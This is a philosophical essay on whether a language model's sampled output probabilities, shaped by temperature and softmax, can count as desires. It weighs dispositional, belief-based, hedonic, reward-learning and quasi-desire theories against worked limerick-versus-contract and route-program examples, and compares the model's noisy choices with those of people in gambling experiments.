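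A better baseline might be the same network before reinforcement learning. The comparison would reveal changes like the contract answer's earlier rise from 30% to 76%. But training can also make a model more likely to use a stock phrase or a bulleted list, so an increase over the baseline doesn't show that training created a desire.

The last candidate is a level that the probability has to stay above across a range of settings. For a one-word choice between two options, this turns out to be a cut-off on the gap between the logits. The leading option's probability falls as the temperature rises, so only the highest temperature in the range matters. To stay at or above a level c up to a temperature T_max, the leading option needs

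gap ≥ T_max × ln(c / (1 − c))

For a level of 60% and temperatures up to 2, the gap has to be at least 0.81, so the limerick just passes with a gap of 0.85. If the range went up to 2.5, the required gap would be 1.01 and the limerick would fail. A level of 50% requires no minimum gap, so any leading option passes, even one at 50.1%. This cut-off is an improvement because it doesn't change when a user adjusts the temperature, but someone still has to choose the level and the range.

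With longer answers, testing across a range of temperatures can expose accidents of wording. Neither accepting nor declining the second proofreading job keeps a probability above one half at all temperatures from 0.2 to 1, so neither would count as wanted. That seems right, since declining gets its lead from having two words for "no". This rule is the strongest of the five, and the natural next step is to vary other things besides temperature.

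### Varying the question

Manley and Wasserman give an example that shows why one case isn't enough. A concrete block withstands almost any blow, but a chain reaction breaks it if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and force. The block is not fragile, even though it is certain to break in that case. Similarly, a model might name the contract every time it is given one peculiar wording and almost never when given any other. A probability cut-off applied to that one prompt would give the wrong answer, however high the cut-off was.

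Vetter argues that the strength of a disposition depends on the variety of cases in which it shows, as well as their number. Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her, and only then. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, but also when they stare at her, ask her politely to wait or fail to bring the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry in about the same proportion of cases, Betty is more irascible because more kinds of things set her off. Vetter notes that a warning about Betty is also more useful, because it is easier to avoid shouting than to avoid everything that annoys her. By analogy, a model that picks limericks when choosing tasks, prizes and topics of conversation has a stronger leaning towards them than one that picks them only in answer to one question.

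A model's answers can vary between samples of the same wording or between different wordings. For example, two models might be asked the question about tasks in a hundred wordings. Model A names the limerick with a probability of 70% for every wording. Model B always names the limerick for 70 of the wordings and always names the contract for the other 30. If an experimenter runs each wording equally often, both models name the limerick 70% of the time.

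Whether the two models have the same disposition depends on how we treat chance within a case. Vetter raises the problem with an object that has a 99% chance of breaking each time someone drops it. The object is surely fragile, but on a strict reading we cannot say that it *would* break in any kind of drop. Manley and Wasserman suggest counting the cases in which it would *probably* break. If "probably" means more than one half, model A passes for all hundred wordings and model B for 70. If it means more than 80%, model A passes for none and model B still passes for 70. The result depends on two cut-offs, one for the chance within a case and one for the share of cases.

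Vetter prefers to define each case so specifically that it includes the outcome, and then to do a single count, which gives both models 70%. She also objects that a disposition to have a high chance of breaking is not a disposition to break, though D. H. Mellor accepts something like a disposition to have a certain chance in the case of coins. Vetter's single count is simpler, but for language models it combines two sources of variation that an experimenter would want to separate. Model A does much the same calculation every time, and its answers vary because of the sampler, while model B responds differently to different wordings.

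Either way, someone has to decide which cases to include and how much each should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious difficulty for Manley and Wasserman and for Vetter. There are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and it isn't clear what it means for one infinite set of cases to be a certain proportion of another. Prompts of limited length are finite in number, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If they all counted equally, the model's disposition would depend almost entirely on how it responds to gibberish. Vetter suggests using a finite set of cases that vary as much as possible in the circumstances that make a difference. An experimenter could do the same with prompts, though she would be choosing them partly by her own sense of which differences matter.

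### In defence of a vague cut-off

Words like "fragile" involve the same kind of choice, so these choices need not make a probability threshold hopelessly arbitrary. In *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, Mellor (2000) compares asking how fragile a thing must be to count as fragile with asking how hot is hot. The answer varies with our interests and the context, as when we call a mouse large even though it would be tiny for an elephant. He adds that such questions are not specific to dispositions, and that philosophers writing about dispositions have been right to ignore them.

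A defender of thresholds can reply that "wants" is vague in the same way as "hot". Nobody can name the exact temperature at which bathwater becomes hot, but some baths are plainly hot and others plainly cold. A developer deciding which of two chores to give a model might reasonably treat 60% against 40% as a preference. Someone deciding whether it would be wrong to overrule the model might insist on 95% across hundreds of varied prompts. Given the same figures, the two could disagree about whether the model "wants" to write limericks without either being mistaken about the model.

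The quantity a threshold applies to has to stay fixed. A handout on Vetter's book *Potentiality*, from the Metaphysics of Entanglement project at Oxford, uses height as an example. Whether a man counts as tall depends on the context, but his being 170 cm does not. The handout concedes that such a fixed measure is harder to find for fragility. For a model, the closest equivalent would be a full record of its probabilities over a stated range of prompts and settings. People could then set the threshold for "want" wherever their purposes required.

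Some evidence suggests that people judge ordinary dispositions in this flexible way. *Context-dependence of dispositional ascriptions* reports three experiments on how strongly people think things have dispositions such as vulnerability, fragility, flammability and solubility. People judged a disposition stronger when it would show itself in a situation that was actual rather than merely possible, that someone intended to bring about, or that had high stakes. On the theory behind the experiments, a disposition's strength is a sum of responses across situations, with more relevant situations counting for more. If people think about fragility this way, it would be unfair to demand a single percentage for desires. The experiments didn't cover desires, though, so they support the defender only by analogy.

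A more cautious defender could drop the threshold and keep only the comparison. On Manley and Wasserman's account, one thing is more fragile than another if it would break in a greater proportion of cases. A brick is more fragile than a steel bridge, although neither is fragile. Similarly, the model might lean more towards the limerick than the contract, whether or not it wants to write either.

This defence answers the complaint that every cut-off is arbitrary or vague, but Mellor's comparison with heat shows that it assumes a more probable output is, for that reason, more wanted. The vague boundary of "hot" is harmless because a hotter bath has more of what the word describes. A vague cut-off on probability would be just as harmless if that assumption held.

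### Probable but unwanted, wanted but improbable

People are often very likely to do things they don't want to do. Vetter quotes the philosopher Michael Fara, who writes that he may be "disposed to stutter". A man might be almost certain to stutter when he says his own name, in any company, and wish each time that he could stop. A facial tic can be just as regular and unwelcome. Such tendencies would pass every cut-off considered so far, including a high one across varied circumstances. If a model opens 99% of its replies with "Certainly", whatever the topic and temperature, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the tendency resembles a wish or a stutter.

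A person can also want something and never act on it. A woman might love to sleep late on weekdays but care more about keeping her job, and so get up at six on all 250 working days of the year. Judged by how often she sleeps late on those days, she has no desire to do so, but in fact she does have that desire and a stronger one always outweighs it.

A dispositional theorist has a good reply to this second case. The woman's job masks her disposition to sleep late, much as packing masks the fragility of a glass, and on holiday she sleeps until ten. If we count a wide enough range of cases, including some in which the job doesn't matter, the totals will reflect her desire. The same applies to a model that always chooses the limerick over the contract. If it reliably chose the contract over a dozen other tasks, the fact that it never chose it over the limerick would be weak evidence that it had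 no leaning towards proofreading. But counting more cases doesn't resolve the example of the stutter, because the man stutters on holiday too.

An answer's probability also doesn't show how strong a desire for it would be. Even if a model's logits were the strengths of its desires, the probabilities would depend only on the differences between them, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as logits of 2, 1 and 0. A 50/50 split could therefore come from a model that badly wanted both tasks or from one that barely cared about either. At a temperature of 1, the contract would come up about once in 22,000 runs whether the logits for the limerick and the contract were 100 and 90 or 10 and 0.

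Suppose that in 1% of runs a model says it would like to stop working, and an experimenter asks the question in 500 separate conversations. She should expect about five such answers, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 0.99. If she publishes the most striking conversation, readers may well take it as a sign of something the model had kept hidden, even though a 1% tendency was almost certain to produce such an answer.

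The 99% is the chance that at least one of the 500 runs produces the answer, and the chance in each conversation is still 1%. If a threshold of one half applied to the whole series, the model would want to stop working with 69 planned runs but not with 68, since 1 − 0.99^69 is just over 0.5. The model is the same in both cases. Repeating the question makes the answer more likely to appear at least once, but does not make it any more of a desire.

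## What structure a tendency needs to count as a desire

Suppose two programs choose routes for a delivery van. Fifteen roads, A to O, lead out of the depot, and each morning a dispatcher tells both programs which road goes to that day's customer. Whichever road the dispatcher names, the first program picks it 30% of the time and each of the other fourteen 5% of the time. The second program picks road A 95% of the time, whatever the dispatcher says.

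Under a threshold of one half, the second program would have a desire and the first would have none. But the first behaves more like something that wants to reach the customer, because its choices depend on where the customer is. If the customer is equally likely to live on any of the roads, the first program chooses correctly on 30% of mornings and the second on about 7%, which is no better than a blind guess. An observer could easily miss this on mornings when the customer lives on road A, because the second program is then right 95% of the time and the first only 30%.

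The first program's 30% changes a lot with temperature. If the program uses a softmax, the named road is 6 times as likely as any other single road at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it is 36 times as likely, and the program picks it 72% of the time. At 2 it is about 2.4 times as likely, and the program picks it only 15% of the time. At all three settings, though, the named road is the most likely choice, and it stops being so as soon as the dispatcher names another.

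A few lines of code could produce these odds, so neither program has to want anything. But a weak tendency can evidently have more of the structure of a desire than a strong one. Philosophers have proposed several structures that might distinguish a desire from a mere tendency, and each suggests something to look for in a model's answers.

### Acting on beliefs and finding other means

On Stalnaker's theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This separates the two programs, because the first changes its behavior depending on what the dispatcher tells it. The stutter passed every threshold, but it is not a desire on this theory, because the man would not start drinking coffee in order to stutter more if he learned that coffee had that effect.

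In the opening case, the experimenter could apply this by changing what the model has reason to believe about the results of its answer. She might tell it that someone has mixed up the forms, so that anyone who names the limerick will get the contract, and vice versa. A model that wanted to write a limerick, and understood this, should now tend to say "contract". If it still says "limerick" 70% of the time, the tendency is probably toward the word rather than the task. She would also have to ask the model which task will follow each answer, because a model that misunderstood the mix-up would give the same result.

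A crude copying rule can look like a response to belief. The first program might favour whichever letter appears in the dispatcher's message. To test this, the dispatcher could write that the customer does *not* live on road D, or that she lives on the road after C. A program that copies letters would wrongly favour D after the first message and C after the second.

Critics usually object that Stalnaker's theory counts too many things as having beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on this theory even a simple reinforcement learning program could have beliefs, provided that its responses to changes in its surroundings promoted its goals. They see a similar risk in interpretationism, the view that a thing has beliefs and desires if an interpreter can make good sense of its behaviour by attributing them. On some versions, even a thermometer might have desires. Daniel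 Dennett, a leading interpretationist, avoids this by requiring that attributing beliefs and desires explain a thing's behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. The route program fails Dennett's test, because its fifteen probabilities already explain everything it does.

William James suggested a further requirement in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), that the goal stay fixed while the means change. He compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If someone puts a card between the filings and the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein similarly ask whether a language model takes a wide range of means to promote a unified goal.

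The opening case contains no obstacle, but the experimenter could add one by replying that another writer has already taken the limerick. A model that wanted to write it might ask whether a second limerick would be welcome, or offer to put its notes on the contract into verse. If the model only says that the contract is fine, that is weak evidence against a desire, because developers train models to be accommodating and a polite person might say the same.

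A navigation app also finds a new route when a road closes, and hardly anyone thinks the app wants to get home. A defender of James's test can answer that the app has a very narrow range of means. It can pick another road, but it can't suggest taking the train tomorrow or phone a friend for a lift. This makes the condition a matter of degree, much as the thresholds were, but the degree at least depends on something relevant, which is how many different obstacles the system can get around in pursuit of the same thing.

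### Radio Man

In *Putting Rationality in its Place*, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He isn't hoping to hear music or the news, and silence doesn't bother him. Philosophers now call this character Radio Man.

We can fill in Radio Man's story so that he passes both tests above. He tries the switch of anything he takes to be a radio, leaves it alone if he learns that it is a toaster, plugs in a radio that has no power, and borrows batteries when there is no socket. The stutterer does nothing like this in order to stutter, so Radio Man is a much harder case for anyone who thinks desire requires more than behaviour.

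Quinn concluded that Radio Man's state gives him no reason to turn radios on, because it moves him to do so without making it seem worthwhile. This leaves open whether he *wants* to turn them on. Some philosophers argue that he doesn't, because desires give us reasons to act and his state gives him none. A dispositional theorist can reply that desires don't always give us reasons, and that Radio Man does want the radios on, but his desire is pointless, like a child's urge to step on every crack in the pavement.

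If Radio Man has no desire, then a record of a model's outputs could never establish one by itself, however varied the prompts, because his behaviour could be just as rich without any desire. If he does have one, a rich enough pattern of behaviour is sufficient for desire, and a model could want to write limericks even if nothing about them appealed to it. Our intuitions about him are not very strong evidence either way. The story depends on his having no thought that makes turning on a radio seem a good idea, and it is hard to picture a man borrowing batteries to turn one on in an empty house without imagining that he has such a thought.

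### Pleasure, attention and seeing something as good

On the hedonic theory, Radio Man has no desire for the radios to be on because he isn't disposed to enjoy it when they are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a person could have moral desires of the kind Kant described, which move her to act out of duty and give her no pleasure. For example, a woman who visits a disagreeable uncle every Sunday may want to do right by him without enjoying the visit or the thought of having made it.

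A language model's statement that it enjoys writing limericks is itself a sampled output, which might appear in 60% of runs at one temperature and 75% at another. We can treat a person's report of enjoyment as evidence because we have independent grounds for thinking that people feel things and often report their feelings accurately. Those grounds don't automatically extend to a model.

Two other philosophers, T. M. Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu, hold that directing attention is part of what a desire does. Someone who wants a new computer keeps noticing computer advertisements and thinking about what is wrong with her old one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find a counterpart in the simulated townspeople, whose program uses their goals in determining whether a new observation deserves attention.

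Attention alone isn't enough for desire, because a person who is afraid of spiders notices them everywhere. Scanlon's account therefore requires that a person's attention go to considerations that seem to count in favour of the thing desired. Engineers use "attention" differently, for the calculation by which a network draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. A network does this for every token of every text, so attention in this sense is no sign of desire. It would be a better sign if a model reading a long report on local schools kept returning, unasked, to a passing mention of a poetry prize, a pattern that one answer to a direct question can't reveal.

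Quinn himself thought Radio Man lacked an evaluation. On this view, to want something is partly to see it as good in some way, perhaps as pleasant, useful or kind. Critics reply that this condition is too demanding. A hungry baby wants milk long before it can judge anything good, and a man may badly want to pick at a scab while seeing nothing good about it.

A model can easily list the attractions of either limericks or contracts. Suppose the experimenter asks for an explanation after each of the thousand answers. If the explanations in the 300 contract runs are as fluent and confident as those in the 700 limerick runs, the model is probably justifying whichever word the sampler drew. In that case, the explanation comes after the choice and doesn't account for it. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning could at least have influenced the choice.

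### Learning from reward

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) treats action and pleasure as typical effects of desire and defines desire itself by its role in learning. On his theory, a person desires something when her representing it contributes to a reward signal in her brain, which strengthens whatever tendencies led up to it. Schroeder identifies this signal in humans with the release of dopamine. When a boy who wants his father's approval sees his father smile, the sight sets off the signal and makes him more likely to repeat what he just did. By this standard, we can't tell whether Radio Man has a desire until we know whether he would learn from a working radio in the same way.

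The theory seems to confuse what desire is with one way desires grow and change. Suppose an injury destroyed a woman's capacity to learn from rewards but left the rest of her mind intact. On a hot day she might still feel thirsty, think about water and walk to the tap, and it would be strange to deny that she wanted a drink. Schroeder can reply that ordinary judgments about such unusual people may be wrong, since science sometimes shows that a familiar thing, such as water, has a surprising nature.

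This theory fits language models poorly, although reinforcement learning makes it look promising. Training can change the network even if the network represents nothing as rewarding. When the experimenter asks her question, training is over and nothing scores the answer. The natural conclusion is that a model in ordinary use has no desires, whatever its probabilities. One might still attribute a desire to the larger system that contains the network, the scorer and the rule for adjusting weights. In the earlier example, where training raised the contract answer from 30% to 76%, that system would desire whatever the scorer rewarded, and the 76% would be one effect of that desire.

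Models also learn within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models often perform better after seeing a few examples in the prompt, although their weights stay fixed. But to meet Schroeder's condition, a model would have to learn from outcomes because it represented them as rewards, not just learn from examples.

### Conflicting desires

The woman who gets up at six every working day still wants to sleep late, and the best explanation was that her wish to keep her job masks that desire. The philosopher Lauren Ashwell has developed this idea, treating conflicting desires as dispositions that can stop one another from showing. But the packing is outside the glass, while both desires belong to the woman, and some philosophers hold that nothing internal to a thing can mask its dispositions. They would say that if something in the woman reliably stops her from sleeping late,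 she has no disposition to sleep late. Ashwell argues in *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010) that we should accept internal masks. If she is right, someone can have a desire and never act on it.

The constant competition among a language model's outputs, which makes Ashwell's idea tempting, may be only arithmetic. Probabilities sum to one, so when one token becomes more likely, the others together must become less likely. This is as true of commas and full stops as of limericks and contracts. The sonnet reduced the contract's probability from 30% to 18% in this way, which gives no reason to think that a wish to write sonnets had masked a wish to proofread.

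Real conflict between desires involves weighing. A woman torn between staying in bed and going to work will sleep until ten if she learns that her office is closed, and will find staying in bed less attractive if she learns that the neighbours are having their roof repaired at seven. An experimenter could look for weighing in a model that must choose between writing a limerick and checking a contract by changing the reasons for each task separately. Some runs would say that the limerick is for a sick child's birthday card, and others that a tenant will lose her flat if nobody checks the contract. If the limerick becomes more likely in the first case and the contract in the second, the model is doing something closer to weighing, though it might still only be predicting what a considerate person would say.

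### Desires that shape the odds

All the theories so far look for a desire among a thing's tendencies or in something closely related to them. An older idea is that desires and other reasons affect how likely someone is to do something, but are not themselves probabilities of doing it.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz often wrote that reasons incline without necessitating. In the *Theodicy* (1710), he compares the soul to air compressed in a glass vessel. The air presses on every part of the glass and finally breaks out at the weakest point. Its pressure on the parts that did not break was just as real, and the pressure at a point is different from the chance of a break there. Leibniz thought that the strongest combination of inclinations always prevails, so the outcome is certain even though its opposite would involve no contradiction. On this view, a person resembles a greedy decoder more than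 a sampler at a temperature of 1. Leibniz would have insisted on a sufficient reason for each of the 300 contract answers, and the only one available is the output of a random number generator.

Timothy O'Connor, a contemporary philosopher of free will, does allow for chance. In his view, a person has a power to make choices that nothing beforehand fully determines, and her reasons structure this power by giving her propensities of various strengths. When a woman learns that a friend is in hospital, she becomes more likely to visit, though she may not go. Her concern for her friend is distinct from the probability of a visit, both before and after the news. It helps to explain why the news raised that probability and, if she goes, why she went.

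This view suits the route program well. The closest thing to a desire there is the effect of the dispatcher's message, which multiplies a road's odds against any other by 6, adding about 1.8 to its logit. The view also explains why a probability's level is a poor guide to the strength of a desire. A strong desire might raise the chance of a difficult act from 0.1% to 2%, while a faint one keeps an easy act at 99%.

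Only part of O'Connor's account transfers to a language model. He thinks that a person's desires shape the odds of each open choice, and that the person herself then settles which one happens. In a model, the random number generator determines the outcome, and it would be odd to call that the model exercising a power to choose. But one can accept that desires shape the odds without accepting his account of how the choice is settled.

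A harder problem is that many things change the odds of an action without being reasons for it. Three glasses of wine make a rude remark more likely. In an earlier example, listing the limerick second lowered its probability from 70% to 40%. A reason seems to differ from these influences because it works through its content. The news about the friend would have much the same effect in a letter, over the phone or in French, whereas the effect of an option's place in a list depends on the form of the question. An experimenter could give a model the same information in many forms and check that the odds move together, then make small changes of wording that reverse the meaning and check that the odds reverse too. Passing both tests would show that content affects the odds, but Radio Man would also pass them.

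### Random words and inconsistent answers

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use random sampling as part of an argument against attributing mental states to language models. They imagine asking a New Yorker called Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She tells them to take the F train from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street. She was free to word this in many ways, all of which would have expressed the same belief about trains.

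The tokens a sampler draws from have nothing like this in common. Some mean nothing by themselves, and each draw affects the ones that follow. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that, at any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, and that sensitivity to context can't explain the inconsistency.

They argue that models have no communicative intentions and that the models' words therefore have no meaning. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, her intention determines whether she means the animal or a piece of sports equipment. A desire requires much less, since a dog can want its dinner without intending to communicate anything. So a model might in principle have desires even if everything it wrote were meaningless.

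Part of the argument also applies to desire. A desire should explain a varied set of acts, as Sita's belief explains all the sentences she might have used. If a model says in 700 runs that it would love to write a limerick and in 300 that it would hate to, no single desire explains both answers. A difference in what the experimenter told it can't explain the split either, because the prompt was the same each time.

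The point about individual tokens is weaker. When a man presses the "l" key to begin typing "limerick", that keystroke means nothing by itself, but we don't conclude that he has no purpose. The consistency that matters is between complete answers, which can agree even when their tokens are drawn at random. The model that declined a second job with either "No" or "Sorry" varied its wording while giving the same answer. Only an experiment can show whether the probability of an inconsistent answer is closer to one in three or one in a billion.

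Inconsistency also matters less for choices than for statements. If Sita says on Monday that the F train goes near the university and on Tuesday that it doesn't, one of those statements is false. But if she orders pistachio ice cream on Monday and lemon on Tuesday, she may like both. So a model that chooses one task in 70% of samples and another in 30% gives weaker evidence against a desire than a model that says it loves a task in 70% of samples and hates it in 30%.

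Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that some intentions are implicit, consisting of connections between internal representations and behaviour and requiring no conscious thought. But they argue that if language models have any such intention, it is to predict a missing token. This suggests that the model wants only to predict well. That fits pretraining better than later reinforcement learning, and it fits poorly with sampling, which would do little to satisfy such a desire. Suppose the next word is "limerick" 70% of the time and one other word 30% of the time. A system that wanted its guesses to be right would always guess "limerick" and be right 70% of the time. One that sampled at 70/30 would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

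### A separate agent in each conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein are more sympathetic. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but much weaker evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that desires require. In one of their examples, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A second program could then use the model's internal activity to classify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. The model had a good internal map of the game, but it had learned to produce legal moves, and the result doesn't suggest that it cared who won.

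They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. They draw mainly on an observation by Murray Shanahan and others that a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently. If a model's behaviour shifts with every rephrasing, it is hard to see it as serving one goal.

Their first reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. If a user asks for a poem and then opens a new conversation to play chess, the second agent has the goal of winning but no interest in poetry. Both agents do well at difficult tasks, which suggests that attributing goals to them helps explain what they do.

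In the opening case, this reply would give us a thousand agents, 700 that want to write the limerick and 300 that want to proofread. But in the one-word version the conversations are identical until the draw, and a desire that begins then can't explain why the model said the word. The draw might still *create* a desire. Once "contract" is part of the conversation, it affects every later calculation, and the model may go on to ask for the document, turn down distractions and check the clauses. People sometimes form desires this way too, as when someone tosses a coin to choose between two films and is then annoyed to find the chosen one sold out. We would need experiments on the model's later behaviour to find out whether its choice has such lasting effects.

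The reply also needs a limit, because if a new agent can explain every puzzling change in behaviour, no behaviour will ever count against the theory. The reply is much more convincing when each conversation is long and orderly, like a game of chess, than when it is a single word.

The second reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which produces the varying answers, and that what the model says may differ from what it believes. This could explain why different wordings get different answers, since they suggest users with different tastes. It explains much less well why a thousand copies of the *same* prompt get two answers, since nothing in the prompt suggests that 300 of these users would rather see the contract checked. A defender of this reply would have to say that both answers please the user about equally and that the sampler breaks the tie, but then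 we could not infer a preference for limericks from the 70%.

Pleasing the user is also such a broad goal that almost any answer could serve it. An experimenter could make it more specific by telling the model that this user hates limericks. If the probability of "limerick" then falls sharply, and recovers when the model learns that she has changed her mind, a desire to please becomes a serious candidate explanation. The 70% would then depend on the model's guess about what an average user likes.

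Longer tasks provide better evidence of desire. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents break a large goal into smaller ones, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. This is the kind of persistence James saw in Romeo. Goldstein and Levinstein also give three reasons for caution: a user's instructions supply the goal, each session starts afresh, and training may produce only shallow habits that vary with the prompt.

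The first of these seems the least troubling, because people often adopt their employers' goals and come to care about them. The second doesn't apply to agents with a lasting memory, such as the townspeople. The third is the most serious, because a habit that disappears when the wording changes fails the test of content.

Some philosophers think that much simpler behaviour is already evidence of desires. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that when a model uses a new name to refer to something, its behaviour is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions than by describing how the model works inside. For an interpretationist, they say, this is direct evidence of those states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument about the simulated party-planner. Without the goal of holding a party, they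 say, little would unify the character's conversations that day. The opening case involves only a single word, so there is nothing for a desire to unify.

### Quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes the systems we converse with as quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a thing that desires it. An interpretationist would say that this makes it a desire. Chalmers does not claim this, so his term lets us discuss a model's goals without first settling what a desire is.

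As Chalmers notes, this makes quasi-desires easy to have. His example is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which we can interpret as desiring to cover the floor of an apartment. Radio Man obviously has quasi-desires, and the first route program might have a weak one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that the concept fits ELIZA, a basic early chatbot, as well as it fits a modern language model, although talking to the two is a completely different experience. The complaint identifies a real limit of the term, which lets people discuss what a model is aiming at but leaves open whether anything in the model deserves to be called a desire.

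Chalmers identifies the bearer, the thing we talk to, with a *thread*, a series of steps in which each inherits the record of the conversation so far. He doesn't identify it with a machine or a model because a company may pass one conversation between several machines, or even between models. On this view, the thousand runs of the opening case are a thousand bearers, each of which gives one answer. The 70% is a statistic about the whole group, much as 70% of a town's residents may prefer tea to coffee although no resident has a 70% preference for tea. The comparison isn't exact, because every thread had the same 70/30 odds before its draw. But those odds came from the network, which on his account is not what we are talking to.

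Instability is a problem for quasi-desires too, because no interpretation fits behaviour that is too erratic. Chalmers answers that a consistent core is enough. A model may lack quasi-desires in areas where it contradicts itself and still have many elsewhere. He thinks experience with current models suggests a reasonably large core. On this view, a model could have a quasi-desire to be helpful, which shows in nearly everything it writes, but none about limericks.

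Congdon doubts that the core is so large. A single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's apparent beliefs, and he thinks a state that reverses so easily is better described as a prediction that depends heavily on context. He grants that a few preferences persist across contexts, such as the support for animal welfare he sees in Claude models.

The villain prompt is less decisive than it looks. An actor playing a murderer speaks and moves differently on stage, but he keeps his own desires and would stop to help if someone in the audience collapsed. So it matters whether any of the earlier pattern survives in the role. If a model playing a villain dropped the part when a user mentioned a real emergency, that would suggest the instruction had masked a leaning towards helping people. If it stayed in character, there was probably no such leaning left to mask in that conversation.

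## Noisy choice in people and animals

An engineer can lower a model's probability of naming the limerick from 70% to 60% by raising the temperature from 1 to 2, without retraining the model or persuading it of anything. A tendency that an outsider can change so easily hardly seems to be the system's own desire. If a stranger could change how often a man visited his mother by turning a dial, we might doubt that he visited her because he wanted to.

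This objection combines two complaints, that the choice is partly random and that someone else controls how random it is. Both are also true of people to some extent, and we still think people have desires. People often choose differently when they face the same options twice, and a deadline, a bad night's sleep or a few drinks can make their choices more erratic.

### Repeated gambles

Economic theory in the 1940s assumed that someone who prefers one gamble to another will choose it every time. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) allowed for people who sometimes choose the other. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, they offered bets on poker dice to ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen. Each player received a dollar at the start of a session. If he accepted a bet, he rolled five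 dice and tried to beat the hand shown on a card. He won between 2.5 cents and $5.07 if he succeeded and lost 5 cents if he failed.

The experimenters made the same offer several times and counted a player as indifferent if he accepted it half the time. This let them measure how much he valued money. Suppose that losing 5 cents has a utility of −1 and refusing the bet has a utility of 0. If the chance of winning is one in six, the bet is worth as much as refusing when the prize has a utility of 5, because 1/6 × 5 equals 5/6 × 1. So if a player accepted half the time when the prize was 30 cents, 30 cents had a utility of 5 for him.

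This method produced a utility curve for every player except one student, who presumably wanted money too, but whose choices were too erratic to show how much. The curves also roughly predicted which more complicated bets each player would accept. Those predictions are better evidence of a stable preference than the curves themselves, since a preference should carry over to new choices.

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave people 100 choices between pairs of gambles and repeated them all on a second occasion. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, lists this among many experiments in which people often switched when they saw an identical pair again, sometimes within minutes. Wilcox also simulated people whose preferences never changed and used 100 choices from each to predict how they would choose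 between new gambles. The predictions explained barely 10% of the differences between these simulated people, although their true choice probabilities would have explained 60% or 70%. Even a stable preference can therefore look unstable in a small sample. Small samples are easier to avoid with a language model, which an experimenter can run thousands of times.

In two experiments, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, found that people chose no more consistently when rounds of gambles were repeated in the same order than when the order changed, so most of the inconsistency probably came from the people themselves. Order could have mattered because a prize may look small just after a larger one, and most experimenters shuffle the gambles between rounds. In the first experiment, 155 people chose between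 pairs of gambles with outcomes from a £1 loss to a £5 gain, and saw each pair four times. Any two of a person's answers to the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time. In the second, 28 people saw 72 pairs twelve times each over three days, and their answers agreed 76.0% of the time.

For comparison, two runs of the model in the opening case would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If a person's answers were independent draws with the same odds for every pair, 80.7% agreement would mean that she chose her favourite about 89% of the time, while the model's figure is 70%. The comparison is rough because people can remember their earlier answers and some gambles are harder to choose between than others.

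People also became more consistent with practice, but their choices came no closer to maximising their average winnings. They increasingly followed simple rules, such as taking the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. So practice may not have removed their mistakes and revealed what they had wanted all along. Similarly, a low temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily closer to what it wants.

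### From Thurstone's judgments to the sampler

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had offered an explanation for this kind of inconsistency in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considers an observer who compares two samples of handwriting. How good each sample seems to him varies from moment to moment around a typical value, and he picks whichever seems better at the time. If the variations follow normal distributions and are independent of each other, then

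S_1 − S_2 = x_12 √(σ_1² + σ_2²)

Here S_1 and S_2 are the typical values of the two samples, and σ_1 and σ_2 are the standard deviations of the variation around them. The number x_12 comes from a table of the normal distribution and depends on how often the observer prefers the first sample. If he prefers it 70% of the time, x_12 is about 0.52. If both standard deviations are 1, the typical values are about 0.74 apart.

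In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choice probabilities that doesn't assume any hidden variation. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) explains that Luce's axiom implies each option has a positive value v, and the probability of choosing an option is its v divided by the sum of the v's of all the options. If we write v as exp(u/T), where u is the option's utility, the rule becomes the softmax formula with utilities in place of logits.

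For a person, T measures how noisy her choices are. If her utility for concerts exceeds her utility for films by 0.85, then at T = 1 she will choose a concert 70% of the time, the same rate at which the model chooses the limerick.

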